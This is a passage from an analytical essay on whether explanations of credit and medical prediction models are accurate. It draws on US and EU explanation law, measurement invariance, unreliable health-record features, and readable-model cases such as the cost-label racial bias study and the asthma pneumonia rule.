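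On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew its two circulars on how these duties apply to complex models, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) had told lenders that they must give specific reasons even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. The second circular, from 2023, dealt with lenders that use AI and pick reasons from a checklist. The regulation and its official comments still require accurate reasons, and the comments contain no exception for complex models. NCLC (2025), a consumer-law organisation, advises lawyers on how to keep using withdrawn guidance in court.

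Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the bureau also removed the provisions that supported *disparate impact* claims from Regulation B, with effect from 21 July. These claims let people challenge a neutral-looking practice because it disproportionately harmed a protected group, such as women. A lender might have had to defend its use of address changes, not just disclose it. This change probably matters more to someone who thinks that a factor should not have counted. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments the bureau received opposed it.

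### European law: the factor and how it was used

The leading European case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a woman identified as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing too low. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit standing.

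This explanation could hardly have described the calculation behind the refusal. CK could see that something was wrong without any view about whether those data measure creditworthiness, which shows how people can check a report of a rule. The Austrian court's expert proposed a more thorough check, in which the company would disclose the data it had used, the formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. It would also list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

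The Court of Justice did not go that far. It held that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A complex formula would not be enough, because most people could not follow it, nor would a detailed description of every step. The company would also have to explain why the score it sent CK differed from the one behind the refusal. If it claims that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must show that part to a court or regulator, which decides how much CK may see.

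The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how much different data would have changed the result. The loan applicant could learn that she would have got the loan with two address changes instead of three. For a complicated model, such a statement can mislead her about what else would work, as with the woman who planned to save $10,000, but it tells her more than the words "address changes" alone.

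Companies in Europe therefore have to say how they used the data as well as which data they used. It is less clear whether they also have to say why a factor bears on the decision. The Court cited official guidelines under which a company should find simple ways to convey "the rationale behind, or the criteria relied on" in a decision, and "rationale" could include the reason for using address changes at all. But the ruling does not require evidence that a factor measures what its name suggests. The judges thought it might be enough to say how different data would have changed the decision, and a company can do that without such evidence.

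The Court also said that the main purpose of the explanation is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. People have a separate right to see their data and check that it is correct.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a newer right to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. The right also covers decisions in which a human took part, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out, while the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those made entirely by machines. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

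Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, an amending law postponed most duties for such systems to 2 December 2027. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) explains that the postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists eleven changes to the Act, none of them to Article 86. So the right appears to have applied since August. A lender might still dispute this, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in one of the postponed sections. It is also unclear whether the phrase "main elements of the decision" requires a lender to say why address changes matter.

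### Whether the factor should have counted

The woman who left a violent partner had three addresses in two years. A US lender could refuse her and give "address changes" as the reason. That reason would be accurate. She could have any wrong entry corrected, but all three of her moves took place.

If she lived in Europe and a machine alone had made the decision, she could ask for a person to review it and tell that person why she had moved. This is probably the best argument for the modest position. She can supply the meaning of the entry, which the lender does not know, and she needs only an accurate report to learn that it matters.

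The reviewer would then have to decide whether moves like hers should count. If moving is correlated with default in the lender's records mainly because people who cannot pay their rent get evicted, her moves are poor evidence that she will default. If it is correlated with default because moving is expensive and uses up people's savings, her moves might be relevant. A correct description of the formula would list two points for each address change in both cases, so it would not help the reviewer decide which is true.

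## Can a feature be shown to mean the same thing across people and over time?

The reviewer's job would be easier if the lender could show that three address changes indicate the same thing about every applicant. Supporters of the four positions disagree about whether anyone could show this. People who treat features as measurements think it is possible and can point to tests that psychologists have used on questionnaires since the 1970s. Sullivan also needs it to be possible, because it would be a way to reduce link uncertainty. Supporters of the modest position can answer that the tests depend on assumptions the data cannot confirm, so nobody should demand them for every explanation. Defenders of readable models mostly want to know which features to test first.

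### Two equally ill patients

Imagine a formula that predicts who will need emergency care and adds 10 points for each medical condition on a patient's record. Anna and Ben use different clinics of the same size, and patients at both have four conditions on average. Anna and Ben have four each. Anna's clinic records 90% of its patients' conditions, so someone like her has 3.6 on record, on average. Ben's clinic records 60%, so someone like him has 2.4. The average over all patients is 3, and the expected attributions are

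$$10 \times (3.6 - 3) = +6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 10 \times (2.4 - 3) = -6$$

Anna will read that her conditions raised her risk and Ben that his lowered it, although they are equally ill and the arithmetic is correct in both cases. Chance variation in individual records makes the problem worse. If each of Anna's four conditions independently has a 90% chance of being recorded, her record has a 66% chance of being complete (0.9⁴). If the chance is 60% for each of Ben's four, his record has a 13% chance of being complete (0.6⁴).

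Engineers could correct the scores by adding the patient's clinic to the formula. Anna's clinic misses 0.4 conditions per patient on average and Ben's misses 1.6. Suppose each real condition adds 10 points of risk, and the number of conditions per patient follows a Poisson distribution, a common pattern for counts. The number of conditions a clinic misses is then unrelated to the number it records. The best formula therefore still adds 10 points for each recorded condition, plus 4 points for Anna's clinic and 16 for Ben's to account for the missed conditions. Compared with the average of 10, the clinic contributes −6 for Anna and +6 for Ben, which cancels the error exactly.

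Both patients now get the right score, but the +6 may well lead Ben to think that his clinic gives worse care, when it only keeps worse records. The correction also needs a label that does not come from the same records. If engineers trained the model to predict later diagnoses by the same two clinics, it would learn that Ben's clinic has healthier patients.

### Levels of comparability

A simple measurement model that allows for differences between groups is:

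$$x = \tau_g + \lambda_g\,\theta + \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the recorded value, $\theta$ is the construct, $\varepsilon$ is a random error that averages zero, and the subscript $g$ is the person's group. The *loading* $\lambda_g$ is how much the recorded value rises when the construct rises by one, and the *intercept* $\tau_g$ is the expected value when the construct is zero. Anna's clinic has a loading of 0.9 and Ben's has 0.6, both with an intercept of zero. Measurement invariance requires the relationship between the construct and the recorded value to be the same in every group. Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) point out in *Measurement Invariance* that the relationship should also be the same on every occasion.

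Invariance does not require groups to have the same average. If Ben's clinic served healthier people, a lower count would be correct.

Because $\theta$ is hidden, researchers need several indicators of it. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, give the example of attitudes to immigration. A survey might ask whether a country should welcome immigrants, support them when they arrive and encourage them to come. Researchers fit the measurement model to the answers from several countries at once, then add restrictions and see whether it still fits:

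| Level | What must be the same in every group | Test | What researchers may compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which indicators reflect the construct | The model fits acceptably in every group | Nothing yet |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Forcing the loadings to be equal barely worsens the fit | How the construct varies with other things, such as age |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Forcing the intercepts to be equal barely worsens the fit | Group averages too |

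"Barely" often means that a standard index of fit, which runs from 0 to 1, falls by no more than about 0.01.

The two clinics fail at the metric level. A third clinic might record every condition but also add a code for a routine check-up to every patient's list. Its loading would be 1 and its intercept 1, so all its patients would seem to have one more condition than they do. If every other clinic had a loading of 1 and an intercept of 0, the third clinic would fail only at the scalar level.

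A fourth level, strict invariance, also requires the random errors to be equally large. Most researchers skip it, according to Leitgöb and colleagues, because it does not affect comparisons of averages, but it does matter when explaining a decision about one person. Suppose a construct has the same average and a variance of 1 in two groups, and a person's recorded value is 2 units above that average. The best estimate of the person's true value is 1.6 units above average if the errors in their group have a variance of 0.25, but only 1 unit above if the errors have a variance of 1. The feature could therefore pass the scalar test and still support different conclusions about people with the same recorded value.

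Even strict invariance is not enough to interpret an explanation, because it concerns how the construct produces the record, while the reader has to infer the construct from the record. The best guess about Ben's health depends partly on how ill people like him usually are, even if his clinic's records are perfectly accurate.

Survey data rarely pass the full scalar test. Researchers often settle for *partial invariance*, in which at least two indicators have equal loadings and intercepts, and simulations suggest that this is enough in many conditions. Others allow small differences in all loadings and intercepts. *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) goes further and argues that measurement invariance is rarely appropriate for comparative research in psychology. This argument has some merit when researchers compare the averages of many countries, since small differences in how questions work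 may cancel out. Ben's explanation concerns one person and one column, so there is no averaging to cancel out such differences.

### Someone has to choose an anchor

An *anchor* is an indicator that researchers assume works the same way in every group, which lets them put the groups on one scale. To see why they need one, suppose that an analyst also has each patient's number of repeat prescriptions and number of abnormal blood results. Patients at both clinics average four of each. At least two different accounts fit these records:

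| Average | Anna's clinic | Ben's clinic, if it records less | Ben's clinic, if its patients are healthier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conditions per patient | 4 | 4 | 2.67 |
| Entries per real condition | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Prescriptions per real condition | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Abnormal results per real condition | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| **Entries on record per patient** | **3.6** | **2.4** | **2.4** |
| **Prescriptions per patient** | **4** | **4** | **4** |
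| **Abnormal results per patient** | **4** | **4** | **4** |

An analyst who uses prescriptions and blood results as anchors will conclude that Ben's clinic keeps poor records. An analyst who uses recorded conditions will conclude that its patients are healthier, and that its doctors prescribe and test more for each condition. In the standard model, which treats illness as a continuous quantity, both accounts also predict the same correlations between the three columns, so data on more patients would not help to choose between them.

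*Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) gives a similar example with five test items. The first three work the same way in two groups. The fourth favours the second group by 0.6 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of a given answer), and the fifth favours it by 0.8. If a researcher wrongly assumes the fifth item is fair and uses it as the anchor, the second group seems 0.8 higher on the trait, and the three fair items seem biased against it by 0.8 each. The predicted answers are exactly the same under both descriptions.

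The usual solution is to assume that most items are fair. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) calls the search for biased items ill-posed without known anchors or an assumption of this kind. In the five-item example, researchers can choose the account with the smallest total bias. This rule works here because the correct account has a total of 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, while the mistaken one has 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 2.6. It would fail if most items were biased in the same direction.

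Researchers can also choose anchors by judgement. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) tests whether a scale works the same way across racial groups, using four anchor items that the researchers expected to be comparable. That expectation has to come from knowledge of the questions and the people answering them.

A difference between clinics can pass every invariance test if it reduces all the measures by the same proportion. Suppose Ben's patients struggle to get appointments, so his clinic records, treats and tests only two-thirds as much of their illness as Anna's clinic would. Its averages are 2.4 entries, 2.67 prescriptions and 2.67 abnormal results. A group with 2.67 conditions per patient and the same loadings as Anna's clinic would produce the same figures, so the analyst would find full scalar invariance and wrongly conclude that Ben's clinic has healthier patients.

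The tests can still be informative without an anchor. In the table above, recorded conditions and prescriptions clearly relate to each other differently at the two clinics, so at least one of these two features must relate differently to illness. To find out which, the hospital group could have a nurse examine a random sample of patients at both clinics. This also assumes that the nurse is equally thorough at both, but that assumption is much easier to defend and check.

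### One column and unrecorded groups

Most features in a lending or hospital model are single columns, so the usual tests can't be used on them. Statisticians are working on invariance tests for single questions, as in *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026), but they have to work out which parameters they can meaningfully estimate. For example, if the only data is a count of recorded conditions, an average of 2.4 could mean that patients have four conditions on average and 60% are recorded, or that they have 2.67 and 90% are recorded.

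The tests also compare groups, so whoever runs them has to know what the groups are. The lender has no column that distinguishes evicted tenants from students or from people escaping violence. Comparing groups on one trait at a time can also miss differences that appear only when traits are combined. Wallin and Huang describe how a test item might look nearly fair when researchers compare girls with boys, and multilingual pupils with others, but still work differently for multilingual girls.

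Software can search recorded characteristics for groups in which an item behaves differently, or infer hidden groups from the pattern of answers. It doesn't label the hidden groups, so researchers need other information to interpret them. Inferring hidden groups also requires several items, so a single count of moves would not be enough.

The lender could ask applicants why they moved. Suppose it phoned 100 applicants under 25 and 100 over 40, all with three address changes, and found that 10 of the younger group had moved because of an eviction, compared with 60 of the older group. This would be good evidence that three address changes mean different things in the two age groups, and the lender would not need a model of a hidden construct to get it.

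### Diagnoses missing from real records

Many hospital records contain measurements that offer a partial check on diagnosis codes. In *Temporal relationship of computed and structured diagnoses in electronic health record data*, Schulz, Young and colleagues (2021) used records from 2012 to early 2019 from Yale New Haven Health, an American health system. They looked for patients with two blood pressure readings of at least 140/90, taken 30 or more days apart. For diabetes, they used two results of at least 6.5% on a blood test of long-term sugar levels.

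Among patients with no matching diagnosis on record before their first high reading, 39.8% of those who met the threshold for hypertension never got a matching code, compared with 5.2% for diabetes. Among everyone who met the threshold, including those with an earlier diagnosis, the figures were about 23% for hypertension and just over 2% for diabetes.

The codes also often came late. Among patients who got one after their second high reading, the average delay was 389 days for hypertension and 166 for diabetes. So someone who joined the health system last year tends to have fewer codes than an equally ill person who joined ten years ago.

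These figures are a serious problem for a feature such as "number of conditions". A patient whose only illness is diabetes will nearly always have a count of 1, while a patient whose only illness is hypertension will quite often have a count of 0. Some patients without a code may not have had hypertension, since nervousness at the doctor's can raise blood pressure. The study shows how much recording can differ between conditions within one organisation. Schulz and colleagues did not investigate why codes were missing. They also did not compare groups of patients, so the study does not show that records capture less illness at some clinics than at others.

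A doctor who treats one of these patients can see the readings and may not need the code, but an engineer who uses only the codes does not have the readings. Building the feature from the readings where possible would be better, though it would still miss people who rarely see a doctor.

### Two months' wages in one month

Universal Credit, the British benefit whose income calculation Jacobs and Wallach criticised, shows that a feature can lack stable meaning even when its definition is exact and every entry is correct. Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady who earned £472 a month, was one of four working single mothers in the Court of Appeal case *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020). She was paid on the last working day of the month, and her assessment periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-last day of the next. When a month ended on a weekend,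 her employer paid her early, so two wages could fall into one period.

The benefit formula is perfectly readable. When the case began, the government deducted 63% of whatever someone in her position earned above a monthly work allowance of £192. In two ordinary months it would deduct

$$2 \times 0.63 \times (472 - 192) = £352.80$$

If a claimant's two monthly wages of £472 fell in the same period, the benefit system would deduct 0.63 × (944 − 192) = £473.76 for that period and nothing for the next. She would lose £120.96 because the second period's £192 allowance went unused. A recorded income of £944 could mean that a claimant earned £944 a month or that she earned £472 a month and had an early payday.

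The two courts disagreed about the feature's legal meaning. The regulations required officials to use "the actual amounts received in that period". The High Court thought this still required an adjustment when some of the money belonged to another month. The Court of Appeal thought it did not, so on its reading £944 was Johnson's earned income for the period. It still ruled for the claimants, because it found the government's refusal to fix the problem irrational. The government had argued that an automated system for millions of people needs clear inputs that nobody has to interpret.

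Regulations from November 2020 let officials move one of the two wages to another period, and the system has done this automatically since August 2021, according to *Universal credit, earned income and monthly pay* by the Child Poverty Action Group, a charity that represented three of the women. Johnson's solicitors, Leigh Day, said the judges had accepted that the ruling might affect up to 85,000 people.

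The repair covers only people with a regular monthly wage. Someone paid every four weeks has 13 paydays a year, so one monthly period will normally include two, and a tribunal has held that counting both is lawful. "Earned income" therefore still depends partly on an employer's pay cycle. Claimants could discover these problems by comparing the recorded figure with their payslips, without a test of measurement invariance.

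### When the meaning changes over time

A feature's meaning can also change after a model is trained. In October 2015, American hospitals moved to a new edition of the international diagnosis codes. To find diabetes, Schulz and colleagues had to search two groups of codes in the old edition and five in the new one. A model that looked only for the old codes would have missed diabetes in anyone diagnosed after the change. Switching record systems can also corrupt a feature. The same researchers discarded data from before 2012 because transfers between earlier systems had made the dates of onset unreliable. A column for "years since diagnosis" could therefore have been wrong even for patients whose illness had not changed.

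A feature can change meaning when the people it describes change. Van De Schoot and colleagues describe a study in which Dutch researchers gave soldiers a questionnaire about post-traumatic stress before and after deployment to Afghanistan or Iraq. The point at which soldiers chose one answer over another had shifted, so the two sets of scores could not be meaningfully compared. The researchers recommended treating them as measures of separate constructs.

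People may also change their behaviour because somebody is measuring it. One of the four mothers in the Universal Credit case felt forced to leave her job and look for one whose payday did not clash with her assessment period. Publishing an accurate explanation can therefore change what a feature means. Applicants who learn that a lender counts address changes could have their post sent to their parents' house. A count of zero would then include both people who had not moved and people who had moved without changing their postal address, and its link with default would probably weaken.

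Google Flu Trends is a well-known case of changing meaning. From 2008, Google estimated flu levels in the United States from people's searches. Its engineers had chosen, from 50 million common searches, those that best matched official figures on doctor visits. In the winter of 2012–13, Google's estimate was more than double the official figure. David Lazer and three colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that the estimate had been too high in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011. They suggested that changes to the search engine were partly responsible. Google had begun to recommend related searches, and to list possible illnesses when someone searched for symptoms such as a cough, so healthy people may have searched for flu more often. News coverage could have had the same effect.

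In terms of the measurement model, the same number of searches now indicated less flu. People noticed because they could compare the estimates with official figures a week or two later. A lender waits a year or two to find out whether a borrower defaults, and even then it learns only that its predictions have got worse, not which feature changed.

### Do equally accurate models measure the same thing?

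Increasingly, the measuring instrument is itself a machine-learning model. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, asks whether two models that predict a quantity equally well can both count as instruments for measuring it. A simple example shows why they might not. Suppose that two models estimate the temperature on a cold day and a hot day:

| True temperature | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
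|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 9° | 11° | −2° |
| 30° | 31° | 29° | +2° |

Each model is off by one degree on both the hot and the cold day, so the two score the same on a standard accuracy test. But model A has a loading of 1.1 and an intercept of −2, while model B has a loading of 0.9 and an intercept of +2. If a city used model A last year and model B this year, the difference between its hot and cold days would appear to shrink from 22 degrees to 18.

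Žliobaitė found this kind of disagreement in real data. She trained two linear models to infer temperature from different but overlapping sets of chemical sensors, then tested them on readings from a later period. The models had similar average errors and about equally good uncertainty estimates, and both got worse at a similar rate when she added noise to the inputs. But the difference between their temperature estimates varied systematically with the true temperature.

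She calls the missing property *measurement stability*. A measurement is stable if all the models a given training procedure could reasonably have produced give matching values for the same case, in every setting where the quantity keeps its meaning. Establishing this requires training several models and comparing them, because inspecting one model is not enough, however readable it is.

The experiment is small, and Žliobaitė chose the sensors so that the two models would rely on different evidence. It shows that ordinary tests can miss the problem, but not how often the problem occurs. Agreement between models would not prove much either, because they can miss the same things, as risk tools that rely on arrests do. Her conclusion that an unstable measurement is not well defined seems too strong for temperature, since anyone can check both models against a thermometer. Instability is more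 worrying for something like creditworthiness, which no instrument measures directly.

Žliobaitė accepts that an unstable model may still be useful for prediction, but thinks explanations produced after training are meaningful only to the extent that the underlying measurements are stable. This requirement applies when people take an explanation to be about the quantity in the model's name, but not when the explanation claims only to describe one model's calculation.

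A feature's meaning can change over time when the feature is the output of another company's model. Suppose a lender buys a score called "income stability", and the supplier retrains its model every year. The column keeps its name and may predict as accurately as before, even as a score of 70 comes to describe a different sort of person. Before using the new version, the lender could score the same few thousand customers with both versions and check whether the differences are random or depend on things like age, occupation or the size of the score.

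## Do readable models still give misleading explanations?

A model that anyone can read should explain its decisions well if opacity is the main limit on explanation. Its readers can see every feature it uses and how much each one counts, so opacity is not the cause if they still form a false belief about a patient or a borrower. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, where researchers can often compare a model's features and label with blood tests or with what doctors know about treatment.

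### Why sinusitis predicts stroke

A *logistic regression* is one of the most common readable models in medicine. It adds up weighted features, as the loan formula does, and then converts the total into a probability $p$:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j\,x_j$$

The fraction on the left is the *odds* of the event. Raising feature $j$ by one multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta_j}$, so a reader can work out any feature's effect with a pocket calculator.

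Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, used a logistic regression to predict stroke from medical records. The model's top predictors included an accidental injury, a benign breast lump, a colonoscopy and sinusitis, none of which is an obvious cause of stroke.

They attribute this result to differences in how readily people use medical care. The label is a recorded diagnosis of stroke, which requires the patient to go to a doctor who recognises it. Some people with mild symptoms stay at home, and doctors miss some strokes in those who come in. The odd predictors also depend on using medical care. A person has sinusitis on record because they saw a doctor about a blocked nose, and a colonoscopy because they turned up for one. These people readily use medical care, so if they have a stroke, a doctor is more likely to find it.

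Suppose that 1,000 people have sinusitis on their records and 1,000 do not, and that ten people in each group have a stroke. Doctors diagnose eight of the strokes in the first group and five in the second. A logistic regression trained on the diagnoses will report that sinusitis multiplies the odds of a stroke by

$$\frac{8/992}{5/995} \approx 1.6$$

The model is accurate about diagnoses, and anyone can check the sum. But a patient who reads that sinusitis raised her stroke risk by 60% will draw the wrong conclusion about her body, because in this example sinusitis had no effect on that risk.

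Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that researchers measure neither the outcome nor the inputs perfectly in health data, and warn that a model can therefore reproduce and even magnify the mistakes in doctors' judgement. If a hospital used the stroke model to decide whom to test, it would give more tests to people who already get plenty of care. It would then find more strokes among them, and a model trained on the new records would seem to confirm the old one.

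This resembles the example of prior and new arrests, in which heavy policing raised both the feature and the label. The stroke model's predictors were at least so strange that a doctor would probably question them. High blood pressure also gets onto a person's record only if somebody measures it, so its coefficient could contain the same error, but few doctors would question a model that connected high blood pressure with stroke.

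### Normal results at four in the morning

Kervezee, Dashti and colleagues (2024) point out in *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* that a hospital record documents what happened to a patient and when, but usually not why. Doctors also monitor sicker patients more often, so a laboratory test provides information through both its result and the fact that a doctor ordered it at that time.

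Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared how well the results and the timing of laboratory tests predict survival. They used the records of 669,452 patients whom two Boston hospitals treated in a single year, and 272 types of test. For each test, they built simple models of whether a patient would be alive three years later. All the models included age, sex and race. Some added the result and whether the laboratory had flagged it as high or low. Others added the hour and day of the week when the doctor ordered the test and, for patients who had taken it twice, the time between the two tests.

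These were *generalised additive models*, which give each feature its own curve and add up the heights of the curves. They are readable because a person can look at the curve for, say, white blood cells and see that both very low and very high counts go with lower survival.

The white blood cell count is their main example. A high count can indicate an infection, and a low one can follow from cancer treatment or bone marrow failure. Of the patients with a normal count, 94.3% were alive three years later, compared with 86.7% of those with a low count and 87.9% of those with a high one. So far the result means what a doctor would expect. But the picture changes with the time of the test:

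| Normal result | Three-year survival | Abnormal result | Survival, low count | Survival, high count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test at 4 am | 85.4% | Test at 4 pm | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| Test on a Sunday | 87.8% | Test on a Wednesday | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Less than a day after the last test | 78.9% | At least a year after the last test | 97.4% | 95.3% |

Doctors rarely order blood tests at 4 am for patients who are doing well. A readable model given only the results would treat a normal count as equally favourable for every patient, including one whose doctor was worried enough to order the test at that hour.

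Among patients who had taken the same test twice, the result or the timing improved predictions of survival for 174 types of test. In 118 of those (68%), timing predicted survival better than the result did. For 233 of the 272 types, whether the test was ordered at all was related to survival, regardless of the result. An order usually went with a higher chance of death, but for 22 types it went with a lower one, including cholesterol tests and others that doctors order at routine check-ups.

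The 68% is easy to overinterpret. Much of the advantage of timing came from the time between tests, which was the best single predictor for 76 of the 210 types of test that the researchers could study in pairs. When they used only one test per patient, which removed that interval, the result was the best single predictor for 106 of 248 types and the hour of the day for 104. In both versions, combining the result with timing worked best for most types of test, so the results were still useful. For haemoglobin, lactate and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, the result was more informative than the timing. The models were also deliberately simple. A fuller model would include the patient's diseases and drugs, which might account for much of what the hour of the day contributed.

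The hour of the day also has more than one meaning. Early-morning tests are more common among inpatients, but this explained only part of the pattern. Some blood values also rise and fall over 24 hours in healthy people. Agniel and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate these biological rhythms from hospital routines.

Nobody would read "tested at 4 am" and conclude that delaying a blood test helps a patient live longer, but other features are easier to misread. A model might include "number of white cell counts in the past year", and a doctor might read in its explanation that six tests raised her patient's risk. If she ordered all six because he looked unwell, the explanation reflects her own suspicion, but she may take it as independent support.

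### Leaving out the weeks before a diagnosis

Researchers have recently tried to separate what doctors were investigating from what the blood tests showed. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on nearly 2.8 million laboratory values from 3,905 patients with multiple myeloma or ovarian cancer to predict which of 162 complications doctors would newly record within two years.

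A blood test taken shortly before a diagnosis may be part of the investigation that leads to it, so a network could appear to predict a kidney disease that someone already suspected. To check for this, the researchers retested the network, excluding all complications recorded within 30, 60, 90 or 180 days of the last blood values it received.

Leaving out 90 days barely changed the score for predicting death, which was 0.696 instead of 0.697 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score for bacterial infections fell by 0.062. Type 2 diabetes had the lowest score, at 0.589. Predictions for all eight groups of complications stayed above chance even with a gap of 180 days, although fewer than about half of the cases remained for several groups.

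This is fairly good evidence that routine blood values carry information about the body months before a diagnosis, but testing patterns could also have contributed. The network receives 10 to 30 days of results at a time, with a separate entry for each day on which the patient had at least one test, so it could still respond to how often doctors tested the patient during those weeks. The label is also a recorded diagnosis, so patients who see doctors more often have more chances to receive one.

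The study is also relevant to the dispute about opacity. Its network is far harder to follow than a logistic regression, but the researchers could still learn something about what the inputs meant by changing which cases they tested it on.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

In the stroke model, the label was a flawed record of the outcome that doctors cared about. Sometimes developers choose a label that measures something else. The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to find patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Its makers used medical costs as a proxy for medical need, and *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the effects of that choice.

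The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score for enrolment in the programme of extra care. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

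The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, costs in the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so predicted cost understated Black patients' need for care relative to White patients'. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including difficulty in getting to appointments, discrimination and lower trust in doctors.

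A readable formula would not have avoided this. Suppose that a hospital predicted next year's cost in dollars with

$$\text{cost} = 1{,}000 + 1{,}500 \times \text{conditions} + 500 \times \text{specialist visits}$$

and called the result a health risk score. Two patients have four conditions each, and the average number of specialist visits is three. One patient went to a specialist six times, which adds $1,500 to his score. The other lives far from the clinic and went once, which takes $1,000 off hers. She would read that her few visits lowered her health risk, when all they lowered was her bill. Both columns are accurate counts. The explanation misleads her because of the name of the score.

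To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models of their own on the same features, again without race. They then looked at the 3% of patients to whom each model gave the highest scores:

| Label | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
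| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the label from cost to conditions nearly doubled the share of Black people in the top group and reduced that group's share of all costs by about a quarter. An explanation that listed only the features would have left out the choice of label, which made the most difference.

The better label, the number of chronic conditions, is also flawed because it comes from diagnosis codes, and someone who sees doctors less often will probably have fewer codes for the same illnesses. If that was true of the Black patients, the real gap in health was larger than one condition. The blood tests and blood pressure readings point in the same direction, but hospitals have those only for people who came in.

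Doctors corrected little of the bias. The programme asked them to consider patients above the 55th percentile and gave them information from each patient's records and insurance claims. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores, at the same enrolment rates, would have made that figure 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have made it 26.9%. People who know a patient's circumstances and can use their judgement do not automatically correct for a bad proxy.

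The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, while keeping the same features and training process. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. At the time, the group hoped to include similar improvements in a future version of the algorithm.

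In *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, a talk for anaesthetists, Obermeyer (2023) later asked the same question about acute coronary syndrome, in which a blockage suddenly cuts off blood to the heart. He noted that up to 90% of the tests for it in emergency departments find nothing, while missed heart attacks remain a leading cause of malpractice claims. An algorithm might move tests from patients who do not need them to patients who do. But he pointed out that developers first have to decide which variable it should predict, such as the level of troponin in the blood or a certain pattern on a heart tracing. Neither is available for untested patients, who are the ones the algorithm is supposed to find.

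The cost case is often cited as a failure of transparency, and it was one in the sense that outsiders can seldom study commercial algorithms. These researchers were unusual in having the inputs, the scores and the label. But they needed only to know the label and compare the scores with independent measures of health, which they could also have done for a neural network.

### A readable rule that doctors rejected

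The pneumonia case is the strongest counterevidence. In the 1990s, researchers including the computer scientist Rich Caruana trained several kinds of model. One model produced rules in plain terms, such as that asthma lowered a patient's risk of death.

Doctors could reject this rule because they knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous and that intensive care explained the low death rate. Although the neural network was the most accurate model, the researchers decided not to use it, mainly because it might contain similar rules that nobody had noticed.

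Invented figures show how treatment can reverse the meaning of a feature. Suppose that on an ordinary ward, pneumonia would kill 20% of patients with asthma and 10% of the rest. Asthma would then multiply the odds of death by 2.25. If intensive care brings the first figure down to 6%, the records will show asthma multiplying the odds by

$$\frac{0.06/0.94}{0.10/0.90} \approx 0.57$$

A reader of the model can see that this number is below 1 and ask why. The label here is death, which is about as clear as medical labels get, but it records what happened after treatment.

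In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a generalised additive model, the kind that Agniel and colleagues later used. It was about as accurate as the best opaque models they tried, and doctors could look at each curve. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for similar reasons. Doctors can also remove or redraw one curve in an additive model without changing the others. If engineers instead delete the asthma column and retrain the model, it may learn the same pattern from a column for inhaler prescriptions.

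This counts in favour of readable models. Any doctor who reads the model can see the error about asthma, without knowing in advance to worry about that feature. Mullainathan and Obermeyer could likewise discuss the stroke regression's odd predictors only because they could read them.

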